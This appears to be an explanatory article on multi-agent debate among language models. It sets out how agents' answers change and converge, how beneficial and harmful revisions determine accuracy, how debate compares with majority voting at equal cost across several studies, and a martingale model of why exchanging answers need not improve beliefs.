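# Opinion change and accuracy in panels of language models

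## How a panel of language models works and what is measured in it

A large language model is a program that writes text in response to a prompt. It usually picks each next word partly at random, so one model can give different answers to the same question on different runs. Different models also often disagree. Since 2023, researchers have tried to use this disagreement by giving one question to several models, or to several copies of one model, showing each one the others' answers, and asking for a revised answer. The group is called a panel, its members are called agents, and the procedure is called multi-agent debate.

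Agents in a debate often change their answers, and their answers tend to move closer together. Whether the answers also become more accurate has to be measured separately, because an agent can switch from a correct answer to a wrong one, and a panel can agree on a mistake.

### One debate, step by step

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, introduced the form of the procedure that later studies adapt. In round 0, each agent answers the question alone. In round 1, a script pastes the other agents' responses, including their reasoning, into each agent's next prompt and requests an updated answer. Further rounds can repeat this exchange with the latest responses. After the last round, a majority vote over the agents' current answers determines the panel's answer. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced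 Whom?*, follow this procedure with three copies of one model and three rounds of revision. Du and colleagues mostly used three copies of ChatGPT and two rounds.

One example is a school problem about a treasure chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The correct total is 595 gems. One agent gets this at once, while the other sets up the equation wrongly and arrives at 225. After reading the first agent's solution, the second changes its answer to 560, which is still wrong, and after another exchange to 595.

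Du and colleagues found that agents almost always settled on one answer, although they saw no theoretical guarantee of this. They described the models as relatively "agreeable" and suspected that this came from the later stages of training, in which developers tune a model to follow instructions and produce responses that people prefer. Prompts that made the agents more stubborn slowed convergence and led to better final answers. The paper reports large gains in accuracy, but also debates that ended in confident agreement on a wrong answer.

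"Debate" has another meaning in AI safety, which Du and colleagues distinguish from their own. In the scheme of Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), agents take turns arguing and a human judge assesses the exchange. A panel has no judge, and the debaters revise their own answers.

### Movement, convergence and accuracy

Movement is how much agents' answers or stated probabilities change between rounds, in any direction. Convergence is a decrease in the differences between agents, and consensus is the point at which they all agree. Individual accuracy is the share of all the agents' answers that are correct, and panel accuracy is the share of questions on which the panel's final answer is correct.

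Agreement and accuracy change only if some agent changes its answer, but agents can change their answers without affecting either. If two agents who disagree each adopt the other's answer, they are as far apart as before, and average individual accuracy is the same. Agreement can also rise much more than accuracy. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) asked seven models from seven providers to judge whether pieces of code were correct, and checked the verdicts by running the code. In the first round of debate, the judges changed 11.8% of their verdicts, which raised the share of unanimous panels from 39.5% to 95.2%. The accuracy of the majority rose from 91.8% to 92.4%, a difference of two programs out of 291. These 291 were easier than the full set of 600, because Shu had to drop every program on which at least one judge gave an unreadable response, and those were disproportionately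 the contested ones.

### The accounting rule

On a question with one correct answer, a changed answer can be a beneficial revision (from wrong to correct), a harmful revision (from correct to wrong), or a move from one wrong answer to another. Let *b*, *h* and *w* be the shares of all answers that undergo each of these. Then

change in individual accuracy = *b* − *h*

rate of answer change = *b* + *h* + *w*

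The first line holds because the correct answers after a round are those from before, minus the ones lost, plus the ones gained. Together, the two lines mean that accuracy cannot rise or fall by more than the rate of answer change. Whether it rises or falls depends on whether more correct answers are gained than lost, which cannot be determined from the rate of answer change alone.

Take 100 answers, 60 of them correct, and let 20 change:

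| Beneficial revisions | Harmful revisions | Answers changed | Correct answers at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 20 | 70 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| 5 | 15 | 20 | 50 |

Counting only changed answers would not distinguish these outcomes. If ten more agents had switched from one wrong answer to another, movement would have risen to 30 in every row, with no effect on accuracy.

The same measures appear under various names. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), on single models that correct their own drafts, defines an answer-change rate, two flip rates and a net correction benefit. A table in *HCP-MAD* (2026) gives the figures needed to calculate the net change for plain debate on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. Of all responses, 6.11% went from wrong to correct and 14.85% from correct to wrong, so accuracy fell by 8.74 points, from 81.66% to 72.92%. Under *HCP-MAD*'s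 modified procedure, only slightly more responses went from wrong to correct (6.38%), but just 1.13% went from correct to wrong, and accuracy rose. The table does not separate agents that kept a wrong answer from agents that swapped it for another wrong one, so the share of answers that changed in plain debate could have been anywhere from 21% to 33%.

Studies also differ on whether beneficial or harmful revisions are more common. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) reports more harmful than beneficial revisions across all its tasks combined. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found beneficial changes at least as frequent as harmful ones in all eight combinations of model and test they examined, though outside their main experiment the estimates are too imprecise to show that beneficial changes were more frequent.

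The relation between opinion change and accuracy can reverse within one debate. In *MADIAVE* (Huang and Caragea, 2025), pairs of models inferred attributes of 1,610 products, such as the neckline of a garment, from a picture and a title. When two copies of GPT-4o first saw each other's answers, about 70 answers changed and accuracy rose from 85.68% to 87.42%. By the next round, more answers were getting worse than improving, while the models continued to converge. Phi-3.5, a weaker model, changed about 600 answers in its first exchange, more than eight times as many as GPT-4o, but its accuracy rose by 4.61 points, less than three times as much.

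How many answers are correct at the outset matters too, and a second way of writing the rule brings this out. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) works with two chances, that a correct answer survives a revision (*k*) and that a wrong one becomes correct (*c*). If a share *A* of the answers is correct before the round, the share afterwards is

*A*′ = *A* · *k* + (1 − *A*) · *c*

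Accuracy rises only if *c*, the chance of correcting a wrong answer, is more than *A*/(1 − *A*) times the chance of losing a correct one, 1 − *k*. If 60% of answers are correct at the start, a wrong answer must be more than 1.5 times as likely to be corrected as a correct answer is to be lost. At 90% it must be more than nine times as likely, because there are nine times as many correct answers as wrong ones. If both chances stay constant from round to round, as the theory assumes for a single model, accuracy approaches *c*/(*c* + 1 − *k*) as the rounds continue. This assumption is harder to defend in a panel, where both chances also depend on the peers' answers.

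Some measures compare how likely agents are to correct a wrong answer with how likely they are to abandon a correct one, without accounting for the share of answers that were correct at the start. One is the "correction preference lift" in *Beyond Answer Sharing* (2026). For plain debate on AIME, a mathematics competition, it is below 1, meaning that correct agents were more likely to switch to a wrong answer than wrong agents were to switch to a correct one. Accuracy can still rise in that case if fewer than half of the answers are correct to begin with.

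### From the agents' answers to the panel's answer

Suppose two of three agents answer A and one answers B, and the lone agent switches to A after reading the others' answers. One agent has changed its answer and the panel has become unanimous, but the panel's answer is still A. If A is correct, individual accuracy on this question rises from two thirds to one, and if B is correct, it falls from one third to zero. Panel accuracy does not change in either case. Batra and colleagues found that, among panels that began with a 2–1 split and ended unanimous, 73% to 83% settled on the original majority's answer, depending on the model.

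Changed votes matter to the panel only when they carry a majority across the line. Shu gives a formula for the simplest version, in which an outside signal replaces one judge's vote:

Δ*A* = P(*m* = 1) · [P(fix | *m* = 1) − P(break | *m* = 1)]

Here Δ*A* is the change in panel accuracy and *m* is the margin of the vote, so a 4–3 split among seven judges has *m* = 1. "Fix" means that the new vote turns a wrong majority into a right one, and "break" means that it turns a right majority into a wrong one. The share of close votes limits the size of the effect and the bracket determines its sign, much as movement and the balance of revisions do for individual answers. Before any debate, 98 of Shu's 600 programs had a 4–3 split, so replacing one vote could have changed the outcome for at most 16% of the programs.

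Hao and colleagues observed the gap between individual and majority-vote accuracy with five copies of GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. On questions where the agents had disagreed, individual accuracy was 45.87% for agents that read their peers' reasoning and 42.17% for agents that reconsidered by themselves. Yet the majority vote over all 4,900 questions was right 77.35% of the time in both conditions. Peer reasoning changed the panel's answer from wrong to right on 107 questions and from right to wrong on another 107.

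Conversely, the accuracy of the panel's majority answer can change while the average accuracy of its agents stays the same. Suppose a panel of three is unanimously right on one question and wrong by 2–1 on another. If one agent then switches to a wrong answer on the first question and one switches to the right answer on the second, four of the six individual answers are still correct, but the majority is now right on both questions instead of one. A study that reports only one of these accuracies therefore doesn't show how the other changed.

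### What to compare a debate with

When a panel scores higher after a debate than a single model, the cause may be something other than the exchange between its members. Researchers use three comparisons to rule out these other explanations.

The initial vote is the majority answer of round 0, before any agent has seen another's work. If the debate beats it, the gain cannot come merely from pooling several answers. Du and colleagues made a comparison of this kind on 100 arithmetic problems, in which a single agent solved 67.0%, a majority vote of several agents 69.0%, and the debating panel 81.8%. But the debate also uses more model calls than the initial vote (twelve instead of three in the set-up of Batra and colleagues), so it might win only because the agents had more opportunity to work on the problem.

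In the reflection control, the same agents reconsider the same questions for the same number of rounds without seeing their peers' responses. This measures the effect of reconsidering alone, so the difference between debate and reflection is the peers' contribution. Both conditions must use the same wording to ask for a revision, because the wording affects the result. When Hao and colleagues asked GPT-4o to answer a set of graduate-level science questions again, it changed 8.8% of its answers after a neutral request and 16.7% after an explicit request to reconsider. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, therefore keep the debate's revision prompt and remove only the peers' responses. They also run a version in which each agent receives reasoning about unrelated problems, to test whether any extra text in the prompt would have the same effect. Because that text is coherent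 reasoning, agents may still learn something useful from it, such as a way of doing arithmetic, so it is not entirely neutral.

Self-consistency means sampling many independent answers from one model and taking the most common. To check that debate's advantage doesn't come merely from making more attempts, self-consistency is given as many samples as the debate makes model calls. Huang and Caragea, for example, compared two agents debating over five rounds with ten independent runs. The number of samples can change which method does better. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), debate did slightly better than self-consistency with one sample per agent, but clearly worse than self-consistency with one sample per debate response. Debate can use more computation even when the number of calls is equal, because its prompts grow with every response they include. In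 an experiment by Hao and colleagues, debate with full reasoning used 57% more text than reflection, although each agent made the same number of calls.

A debate can pass one of these tests and fail another. If it beats the initial vote but only equals the reflection control, the gain comes from the models reconsidering their answers. If it beats the reflection control but loses to self-consistency on the same budget, the exchange with peers helped, but sampling one model more often would have helped more.

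### Questions without a correct answer

The accounting rule applies only to questions with a correct answer, because without one a revision can't be counted as beneficial or harmful and accuracy can't be measured. Of the 2,400 questions that Batra and colleagues assembled, 1,700 have a reference answer and 700 do not. On those 700, researchers can still measure how much agents change their answers and whether they converge, and compare both with the reflection control. A difference between the conditions shows that the peers had influence.

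*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) used only questions of this kind. It put 50 survey questions on political and social issues to panels of two or three models, including versions of GPT-5.6. Agents told to be friendly declared strong agreement in 70.7% to 96.3% of their replies, depending on the panel, while agents told to be hostile did so in 9.5% to 19.3%. These differences hardly affected the agents' choices among the survey's answer options, and in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons an agent's last choice was the same as its first. Expressed agreement is therefore a poor measure of opinion change. If most of the agents had switched answers, the experiment would have pointed to a strong effect of debate on their opinions, but it would have given no reason to think the later opinions were better.

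## Whether debate beats voting at the same cost

Du and colleagues, like others who introduced multi-agent methods, compared their panels mainly with a single model. Debate usually did better. But a majority vote often beats a single answer without any discussion. Suppose a model picks the right one of two options 60% of the time, independently on each attempt. The majority of three attempts is then right 64.8% of the time, and the majority of nine is right 73.3% of the time. A debate with three agents and two rounds of revision takes nine model calls, so the fair comparison is with a majority vote of nine.

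*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* raised this objection in 2023 using school mathematics problems. According to *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025), *Should We Be Going MAD?* (Smit and colleagues, 2024) found that debate did no better than advanced single-model methods and that its results were sensitive to the experimenters' settings. *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) then tested five debate designs on nine benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and found no consistent advantage over simpler single-model strategies, even when debate used more computation. *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), by the same group, argued that researchers should rethink how they evaluate debate and should put different models on one panel.

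### What the initial vote already delivers

Choi and colleagues separated the effect of having several agents from the effect of letting them talk. Five copies of a model voted first. In the debate conditions, they then revised their answers over two, three or five rounds and voted again. The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, two small open-weight models that anyone can download and run. They have about seven and eight billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

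The seven tests had between 100 and 300 questions each. They covered arithmetic, school mathematics (GSM8K), the medicine and formal logic parts of MMLU, the choice of a plausible continuation for a text (HellaSwag), common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA), and the choice of the more helpful and less harmful of two texts (HH-RLHF). The averages were:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
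| Initial vote of five agents | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Debate, every agent reads all others, 2 rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| The same, 3 rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| The same, 5 rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

The vote alone raised accuracy by 4.9 points for Qwen and 10.4 for Llama. Debate then lost part of that gain, and longer debates lost more. Choi and colleagues also tried a version in which each agent reads only some of the others' responses. It reached 69.9% with Llama, the best debate result for that model but still 2.5 points below the vote. A version in which a central agent merged the responses scored below a single agent on average with both models. The vote also took only five calls, while two rounds of revision by five agents add ten more.

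The two mathematics tests have a large effect on these averages. On arithmetic, the vote of five Qwen agents was right 99% of the time, while the debating panel was right 76% of the time after two rounds and 67% after three. On the other five tests, two-round debate in which every agent reads all the others scored about one point higher than voting with Qwen and 1.4 points lower with Llama. One point on a 300-question test is three questions. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that debate made these small models' calculations less accurate, and on the remaining tests it mostly shows that debate had no reliable benefit.

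Results were similar with a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. On GSM8K, one agent scored 75.7%, the vote 94.3% and the best debate 94.0%; on HellaSwag, the vote and the best debate tied at 86.7%. Debate beat voting on the medical questions, 84.2% to 82.4%, when the Qwen2.5-7B agents had different professional roles, such as doctor and programmer. This was one of the few results in debate's favour, but the difference is five questions out of 272, and on GSM8K debate between agents with different roles scored almost five points lower than voting.

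Choi and colleagues then tested two variants of debate that favored the majority's answer. In one, an agent that agreed with the previous round's majority kept its answer. In the other, each agent adopted the majority's answer with a probability of 30%. Both variants improved on ordinary debate, but their best average with Qwen was 76.3%, slightly below the panel's 76.9% before debate. The paper explains the general pattern with a theorem about agents' beliefs, which the next section discusses.

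*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports a somewhat more favorable result for debate. In its tests of open-weight models, debate slightly outperformed voting on average, with its many wins nearly offset by many losses.

### Nine calls against nine calls

Choi and colleagues gave the vote fewer model calls than the debate. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, gave both the same number. They tested 23 open-weight models from eleven developers, with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters. In the basic debate, three copies of a model answered a question and then revised their answers twice, each time after reading one another's full responses, for a total of nine calls. The control took a vote among nine independent answers from the same model, with the same randomness settings. In a third condition, a single agent was asked to double-check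 its answer instead of being shown peers' responses.

| Test | One agent | Debate | Vote of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | 55.5% | 60.8% | 62.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.1% | 54.3% | 54.9% |

Debate beat a single agent by 3.3 points on GSM8K, 6.6 on MMLU and 5.7 on CommonsenseQA. When debate was compared with a vote over nine answers, the differences on arithmetic, GSM8K and MMLU were too small to distinguish from chance, and the vote was 2.3 points ahead on CommonsenseQA. Larger panels did not give debate an advantage. Across 276 comparisons, debates with three, five or seven agents scored an average of 0.06 points lower than votes using the same number of model calls.

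The exchange led agents to correct a wrong answer in 7.6% of all agent-problem pairs and to replace a right answer with a wrong one in 4.0%, so it raised individual accuracy by 3.6 points. A vote can reach the same panel accuracy without any agent changing its answer, because the agents that are right outnumber those that are wrong.

The study also had the models write short biographies of 40 computer scientists, and three other models checked each claim against a reference article. Of the claims they could check, 55.6% were correct after debate, 54.6% with one agent, and 64.6% with nine independent biographies. The comparison between debate and the nine independent biographies is less even than the others, because debate pooled claims from only three biographies.

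Two technical faults nearly led Ferreira and colleagues to different conclusions. Debate prompts grow with every round, and for five models that write very long reasoning, they exceeded the maximum length the system could process. The agents then returned empty answers, which counted as wrong and made debate look 1.84 points worse than voting. A rerun with more room removed nearly all of the gap. The second fault favored debate. On GPQA Diamond, eight reasoning models had a limit of 4,096 tokens (word fragments) for working out an answer, instead of 40,960. This hurt the independent answers most, since debaters could finish early by relying on their peers' results. Correcting the limit turned debate's 3.2-point lead into a 0.6-point deficit.

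Similar faults may remain in the MMLU-Pro figures. Qwen3.5-27B scored 78% with one agent, 70% by vote and 53% by debate. Two related models did much worse by vote than alone, which is hard to explain by ordinary voting. Leaving out these three models would increase the vote's average lead from 2.0 to about 2.8 points.

### More rounds and more varied panels

Ferreira and colleagues tested different numbers of rounds on ten teams of three different models. They count the independent answers as the first round, so their one-round result is the initial vote.

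| Rounds | Model calls | Average accuracy on four tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (initial vote) | 3 | 84.6% |
| 2 | 6 | 87.2% |
| 3 | 9 | 87.4% |
| 4 | 12 | 87.5% |
| 5 | 15 | 87.0% |

Nearly all of the gain came with the first exchange. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy peaked at two rounds and then declined, and a team of the weakest models rose from 61.5% to 74.2% in the first exchange, then lost some of that gain. Because the rows use different numbers of calls, the table shows how extra rounds affect accuracy in a panel that already uses debate. It can't show that six calls used for debate are better than six used for voting.

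Debate beat the initial vote here, unlike in the experiments of Choi and colleagues. One likely reason is that a vote of three leaves more errors to correct than a vote of five. The models and tests also differed.

In their main comparison, Ferreira and colleagues always compared votes with three-round debates, although the test of rounds showed that the third round added almost nothing. Comparing a two-round debate with six votes would have tested debate more fairly, at its most efficient. But the vote would also have included fewer answers, so it's hard to guess which method would have won.

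Debate among different models might help even if debate among copies of one model adds little, as Zhang and colleagues proposed. Ferreira and colleagues formed 80 teams of three different models and compared each team's debate with nine votes, three from each model. The debates scored 88.4% and the votes 89.4%, and a repeat with other problems gave almost the same gap. Giving more weight to the votes of more accurate models widened voting's lead from 1.04 to 1.35 points. Combining different models did help some weak teams, but voting helped them more than debate. In the weak teams where debate beat the best member by ten points or more, voting beat that member by 16.4 points on average, compared with 13.5 for debate.

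Debate clearly beat voting in one of the 20 combinations of team type and test. It led by 2.8 points on MMLU, with a team of five agents drawn from four models, the weakest of which was used twice. At the usual level of statistical confidence, about one comparison in 20 would show a clear difference by chance.

The experiment created artificial differences between the models by assigning them personas, such as a Zen master who speaks only in riddles. The most varied teams of personas scored below ordinary debate on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA. Teams with three nearly identical personas lost even more: 4.3 points on GSM8K, 4.2 on MMLU and 7.3 on CommonsenseQA. Playing any role, rather than the variety of roles, seems to have made these small models less accurate.

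### What equal cost means

The debaters' longer prompts add to the cost of nine calls. For example, three agents might answer a 100-token question and revise twice, writing 300 tokens per response and keeping the whole exchange in their prompts.

For nine independent answers, the model reads the question nine times and writes nine responses, which takes 900 + 2,700 = 3,600 tokens. The debate takes the same 3,600 tokens for its nine readings of the question and nine responses, but its agents also read earlier responses. In the first revision, each agent reads three responses, its own and two from its peers, for a total of nine across the panel. In the second, each agent reads those three and the three newer ones, for a total of 18. These 27 responses add 8,100 tokens, so the debate takes 3,600 + 8,100 = 11,700 tokens.

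How much more expensive the debate is depends on the price of reading relative to writing:

| Measure of cost | Vote of nine | Debate | Ratio | Votes for the debate's budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 9 | 9 | 1.0 | 9 |
| All tokens, counted equally | 3,600 | 11,700 | 3.25 | 29 |
| Reading at one fifth of the price of writing | 2,880 | 4,500 | 1.6 | 14 |

The measured values are close to these. In the experiments of Ferreira and colleagues, debates produced 1.06 times as many output tokens as votes of nine, used 3.4 times as many tokens in total and took 1.6 times as long. The ratio of total tokens ranged from 2.3 on arithmetic to 4.1 on biographies. Reasoning models can write less in a debate than in a vote. On GPQA Diamond with the corrected limit, the typical debate produced only 0.6 times as much output as the vote, because agents stopped reasoning sooner after reading their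 peers' answers.

A tie at nine calls each therefore means that debate does worse on most other measures. How much worse is less clear, because each extra vote helps less than the one before. Once a model's most common answer has emerged, further votes rarely change it, and if that answer is wrong, they only add to its lead.

### A small advantage with a larger model

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) view debate more favourably in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, compressed to save memory, on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, and varied the number of agents and rounds. A single step-by-step answer was right 64.3% of the time. The best vote, with ten answers, reached 68.7%, and the best debate, with eight answers (four agents over two rounds), reached 70.0%. Asking one model to refine its own work repeatedly was less accurate than taking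 the single answer.

Every agent was a copy of Llama, so debate's 1.3-point gain over voting, if it is real, has to come from the exchange and not from differences between models. The lead is narrow, at 13 questions in 1,000, and each score has a margin of error of almost three points in either direction. Those margins treat each score separately, so a question-by-question comparison might be more precise. Each score is also the best among several settings on the same questions, which favours debate a little because it has two settings to vary (agents and rounds) and voting has one.

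The comparison also depends on whether the budget is measured in hardware time or in tokens. Wunderlich and colleagues estimated hardware time, counting both arithmetic and the movement of the model's parameters from memory. With their formulas and hardware figures, the 70B model takes about a thirteenth as long to read a token as to write one. The nine-call debate in the example above would therefore use only about 1.2 times as much hardware time as nine votes. The ratio would be much higher for someone who pays the same price for every token.

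Their results agree with those of Ferreira and colleagues on the number of rounds. Extra rounds lowered accuracy with two agents and made no noticeable difference with more than two. In further tests with an 8B model and with BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, extra rounds sometimes helped, but two rounds always gave the best debate result. Ferreira and colleagues had found that voting beat debate by two points on MMLU-Pro, but they used mostly smaller models and one more round. The studies may therefore differ because of the models, the number of rounds or chance.

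Another procedure, mixture-of-agents, beat voting most clearly. Several copies of the model propose answers, a new layer of copies reads all the proposals and writes improved ones, and after a few layers a single model writes the final answer. With five proposers and four layers, it reached 71.4%, 2.7 points above the vote, but it used 16 calls and the vote used ten. The vote's score seemed to have levelled off by ten calls, so more samples would probably not have closed the gap.

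Mixture-of-agents also passes answers from model to model, but no agent has a position of its own to keep or give up. Each layer receives only the previous layer's proposals, so prompts don't grow from layer to layer. Accuracy depended mostly on the proposers. Replacing the final 70B model with an 8B model reduced accuracy only to 69.6%, whereas replacing the proposers with 8B models reduced it to 52.9%. Adding weaker proposers could also lower accuracy. A team of three 70B and two 8B proposers scored 67.5%, while the three 70B proposers alone scored 70.1%.

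Choosing a better model affected accuracy far more than choosing between these procedures. No arrangement of 8B models reached 53% on MMLU-Pro, while a single answer from the 70B model was correct 64.3% of the time and cost less than the largest 8B arrangements. Wunderlich and colleagues recommend voting for budgets up to about three times the cost of a single answer.

### Choosing what each agent reads

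Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim for debate in *Beyond Solo and Consistency*. They say their version is the first to beat voting on every test at the same cost, and that this "ends the debate on whether MAD [multi-agent debate] is valuable". Their panel consists of Grok-4.1-non-reasoning, GPT-4.1-nano and Mistral-small-3.2. Before each revision, a small additional program called the pruner selects which of the previous responses, including the agent's own, an agent will see. It considers the responses one at a time, taking into account those it has already selected.

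The pruner learns from problems with known answers. Passing on a response earns it a reward if the agent then goes from wrong to correct, and an equally large penalty if the agent goes from correct to wrong. Its training therefore targets the difference between beneficial and harmful revisions directly. The training sets had about 100 to 150 problems, and each test had 100. The table gives accuracy, with cost relative to the unpruned debate in brackets:

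| | MATH-Hard | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote, Grok only | 58.5% (101%) | 63.3% (91%) | 61.0% (77%) |
| Vote, all three models | 64.0% (108%) | 62.7% (57%) | 66.2% (79%) |
| Debate without pruning | 65.7% (100%) | 67.5% (100%) | 63.7% (100%) |
| Debate with pruning | 68.2% (99%) | 68.7% (98%) | 66.3% (99%) |

Reading down the columns shows the separate effects of three changes. Moving from Grok alone to a vote of all three models added more than five points on MATH-Hard and MMLU-Pro but lowered the GPQA Diamond score by 0.7 points. Letting the models exchange all their messages added 1.7 points on MATH-Hard and 4.8 on GPQA Diamond, but lowered the MMLU-Pro score by 2.5. Selecting which messages to exchange added between 1.2 and 2.7 points on every test. Exchange therefore beat the vote on two of the three tests without selection, but matched it on MMLU-Pro only with selection.

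The win there is 66.33% against 66.17%, and repeated runs typically varied by two to three points, so "fully outperform" is a strong description. The six-point lead on GPQA Diamond is much more convincing, although the mixed vote cost only 57% as much as the debate. The lower cost may not have handicapped the vote. The paper reports identical figures for a vote of Mistral answers and for a single Mistral answer on that test, which suggests that the table shows each vote at its best size within the budget rather than its largest.

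Ye and colleagues made the best-matched comparison in a later mathematics experiment, which used Grok-4.3 after the older version had become unavailable. The unpruned debate scored 62.2%. A mixed vote of fourteen answers scored 62.5% at 95% of the full debate's cost, and the pruned debate scored 65.2% at 94%. At about the same cost, open exchange among different models did no better than voting, much as Ferreira and colleagues had found, and the pruned debate's advantage came entirely from selection.

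That advantage depended on how the pruner was set up. The pruner starts from a sample of each model's earlier responses, 60 in the main experiment. With ten responses it reached 66.0%, and with 150 it reached 62.3%, slightly below the vote. Without training it scored 63.3%. Because changing one setting can erase the three-point lead, the method should be tested on more than 100 questions.

Part of the improvement from debate may also come from training, and testing this would require comparing a trained debate with a trained vote. The pruner was trained on problems with known answers to learn how the three models behave, while the votes in the main comparison counted all answers equally. Voting can also use this kind of information. In the experiments of Ferreira and colleagues, weighting votes by each model's past accuracy improved the vote.

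Another result suggests that the order of speakers can matter as much as pruning. When Ye and colleagues gave the first round to copies of Mistral, the second to GPT and the last to Grok, debate scored 69.5% on MATH-Hard without pruning and 67.2% with it. On MMLU-Pro, pruned debate scored 68.0% in that order, a larger lead over the vote than in the original order. A later section covers the conditions that make revisions more likely to favour the right answer.

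### Stronger models

None of these comparisons includes the strongest models of late 2026. Choi and colleagues relied mostly on 7B and 8B models from 2024, Wunderlich and colleagues on the Llama 3.1 family, and Ye and colleagues on inexpensive commercial models. Ferreira and colleagues tested some recent models but deliberately chose small ones. A leading model already answers nearly every question correctly on tests such as GSM8K, so debate could hardly improve its score there, and thousands of control runs would be expensive.

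Debate may do better with stronger participants. Among the mixed teams that Ferreira and colleagues tested, debate had a statistically clear lead over voting only in teams made up entirely of strong models, 93.7% against 93.2%. Voting had its largest leads, of two to three points, in teams with at least one weak model. A half-point difference near the top of the scale is weak evidence of a trend, and a proper test would need questions that leading models still often get wrong.

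## Why exchanging answers need not move beliefs toward the truth

Choi and colleagues built a mathematical model to explain why debate did no better than voting in their experiments. In the model, debating agents keep changing their answers, but their accuracy stays the same on average. This result depends on how the agents are assumed to respond to the answers they read. Under other assumptions, exchanging answers does raise accuracy, and according to a rival theorem, debate beats the initial vote.

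### Agents that count answers

In the model, each agent gives every possible answer a positive weight. Its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total weight, and "belief" here means only how likely the agent is to give that answer. If a question has two possible answers, and an agent gives the correct one a weight of 3 and the wrong one a weight of 2, its belief in the correct answer is 3/5, so it is right 60% of the time.

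To answer, the agent draws random probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution. These add up to one and on average match each answer's share of the total weight. The agent then picks an answer using those probabilities. Weights of 300 and 200 produce the same belief as weights of 3 and 2, but the probabilities drawn stay much closer to 0.6 and 0.4.

After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer, including itself. An agent with large weights is hard to sway, because a few more answers hardly change each answer's share of the total weight. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) compares the process to a Pólya urn, an example from probability theory in which someone draws a ball from an urn of coloured balls, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats. In a debate, each answer the agent reads adds one ball.

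### The theorem and its proof

The theorem concerns an agent's belief in the correct answer. If the agents it reads have, on average, the same belief as it does, then its expected belief after the round equals its belief before. A quantity with this property is called a martingale. Another example is a gambler's money in a fair game, which rises and falls but on average stays the same.

For the proof, let *a* be the agent's weight on the correct answer and *S* its total weight, so that its belief is *p* = *a*/*S*. It reads *n* answers, of which *c* are correct. Every answer adds one to the total and every correct answer adds one to *a*, so the new belief is

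*p*′ = (*a* + *c*)/(*S* + *n*)

Only *c* is uncertain. Its expected value is the sum of the beliefs of the agents that gave the answers. Those beliefs average *p* by assumption, so the sum is *np*. Replacing *a* with *pS* then gives

expected *p*′ = (*pS* + *np*)/(*S* + *n*) = *p*

The proof doesn't require the agents to make independent errors, because expected values add up whether or not the errors coincide.

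Identical agents that read all of one another's answers meet the condition in every round, because they start with the same weights and add the same counts. An agent that reads only its own previous answers also meets it. Under the model, debate among identical agents and the reflection control therefore have the same expected individual accuracy.

### One round in numbers

If the agent with weights 3 and 2 reads three answers from peers, each right with probability 0.6, its total weight grows from 5 to 8.

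| Correct answers among the three | Probability | New belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.064 | 3/8 = 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.288 | 4/8 = 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.432 | 5/8 = 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.216 | 6/8 = 0.750 |

The probability-weighted average of the beliefs is 0.024 + 0.144 + 0.270 + 0.162 = 0.6, the same as the starting value. But the belief changes every time, by about 0.086 on average.

Agents' belief in the correct answer rises in 64.8% of cases and falls in 35.2%, but the average rise is 0.067 and the average fall is 0.123, so the average change is about zero. Anyone who only counted how often agents moved toward the truth would wrongly conclude that their beliefs improved on average.

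The next round adds three more answers to a total weight of 8 instead of 5, so they have less effect. The agent's belief moves less each round and settles at a level that differs from one debate to the next. When a panel's opinions have stopped moving, they may be near the truth or far from it.

### Where the gain from voting comes from

If five agents with a belief of 0.6 vote without reading one another's answers, the majority is right with probability 0.683. This is the sum of the probabilities that exactly three, four or five agents are right, which are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078. *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) gives the standard formula for a majority of independent voters, which comes from Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785.

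The vote is eight points more accurate than the panel's members, although no member has become more accurate. The gain arises because a majority vote is correct whether three or all five of the answers are correct, so one or two mistakes don't change the result. When an agent instead updates its belief by counting answers, each correct answer raises its belief in the truth by a fixed amount and each wrong answer lowers it by a fixed amount. The average belief therefore depends only on the average number of correct answers, which the exchange doesn't change.

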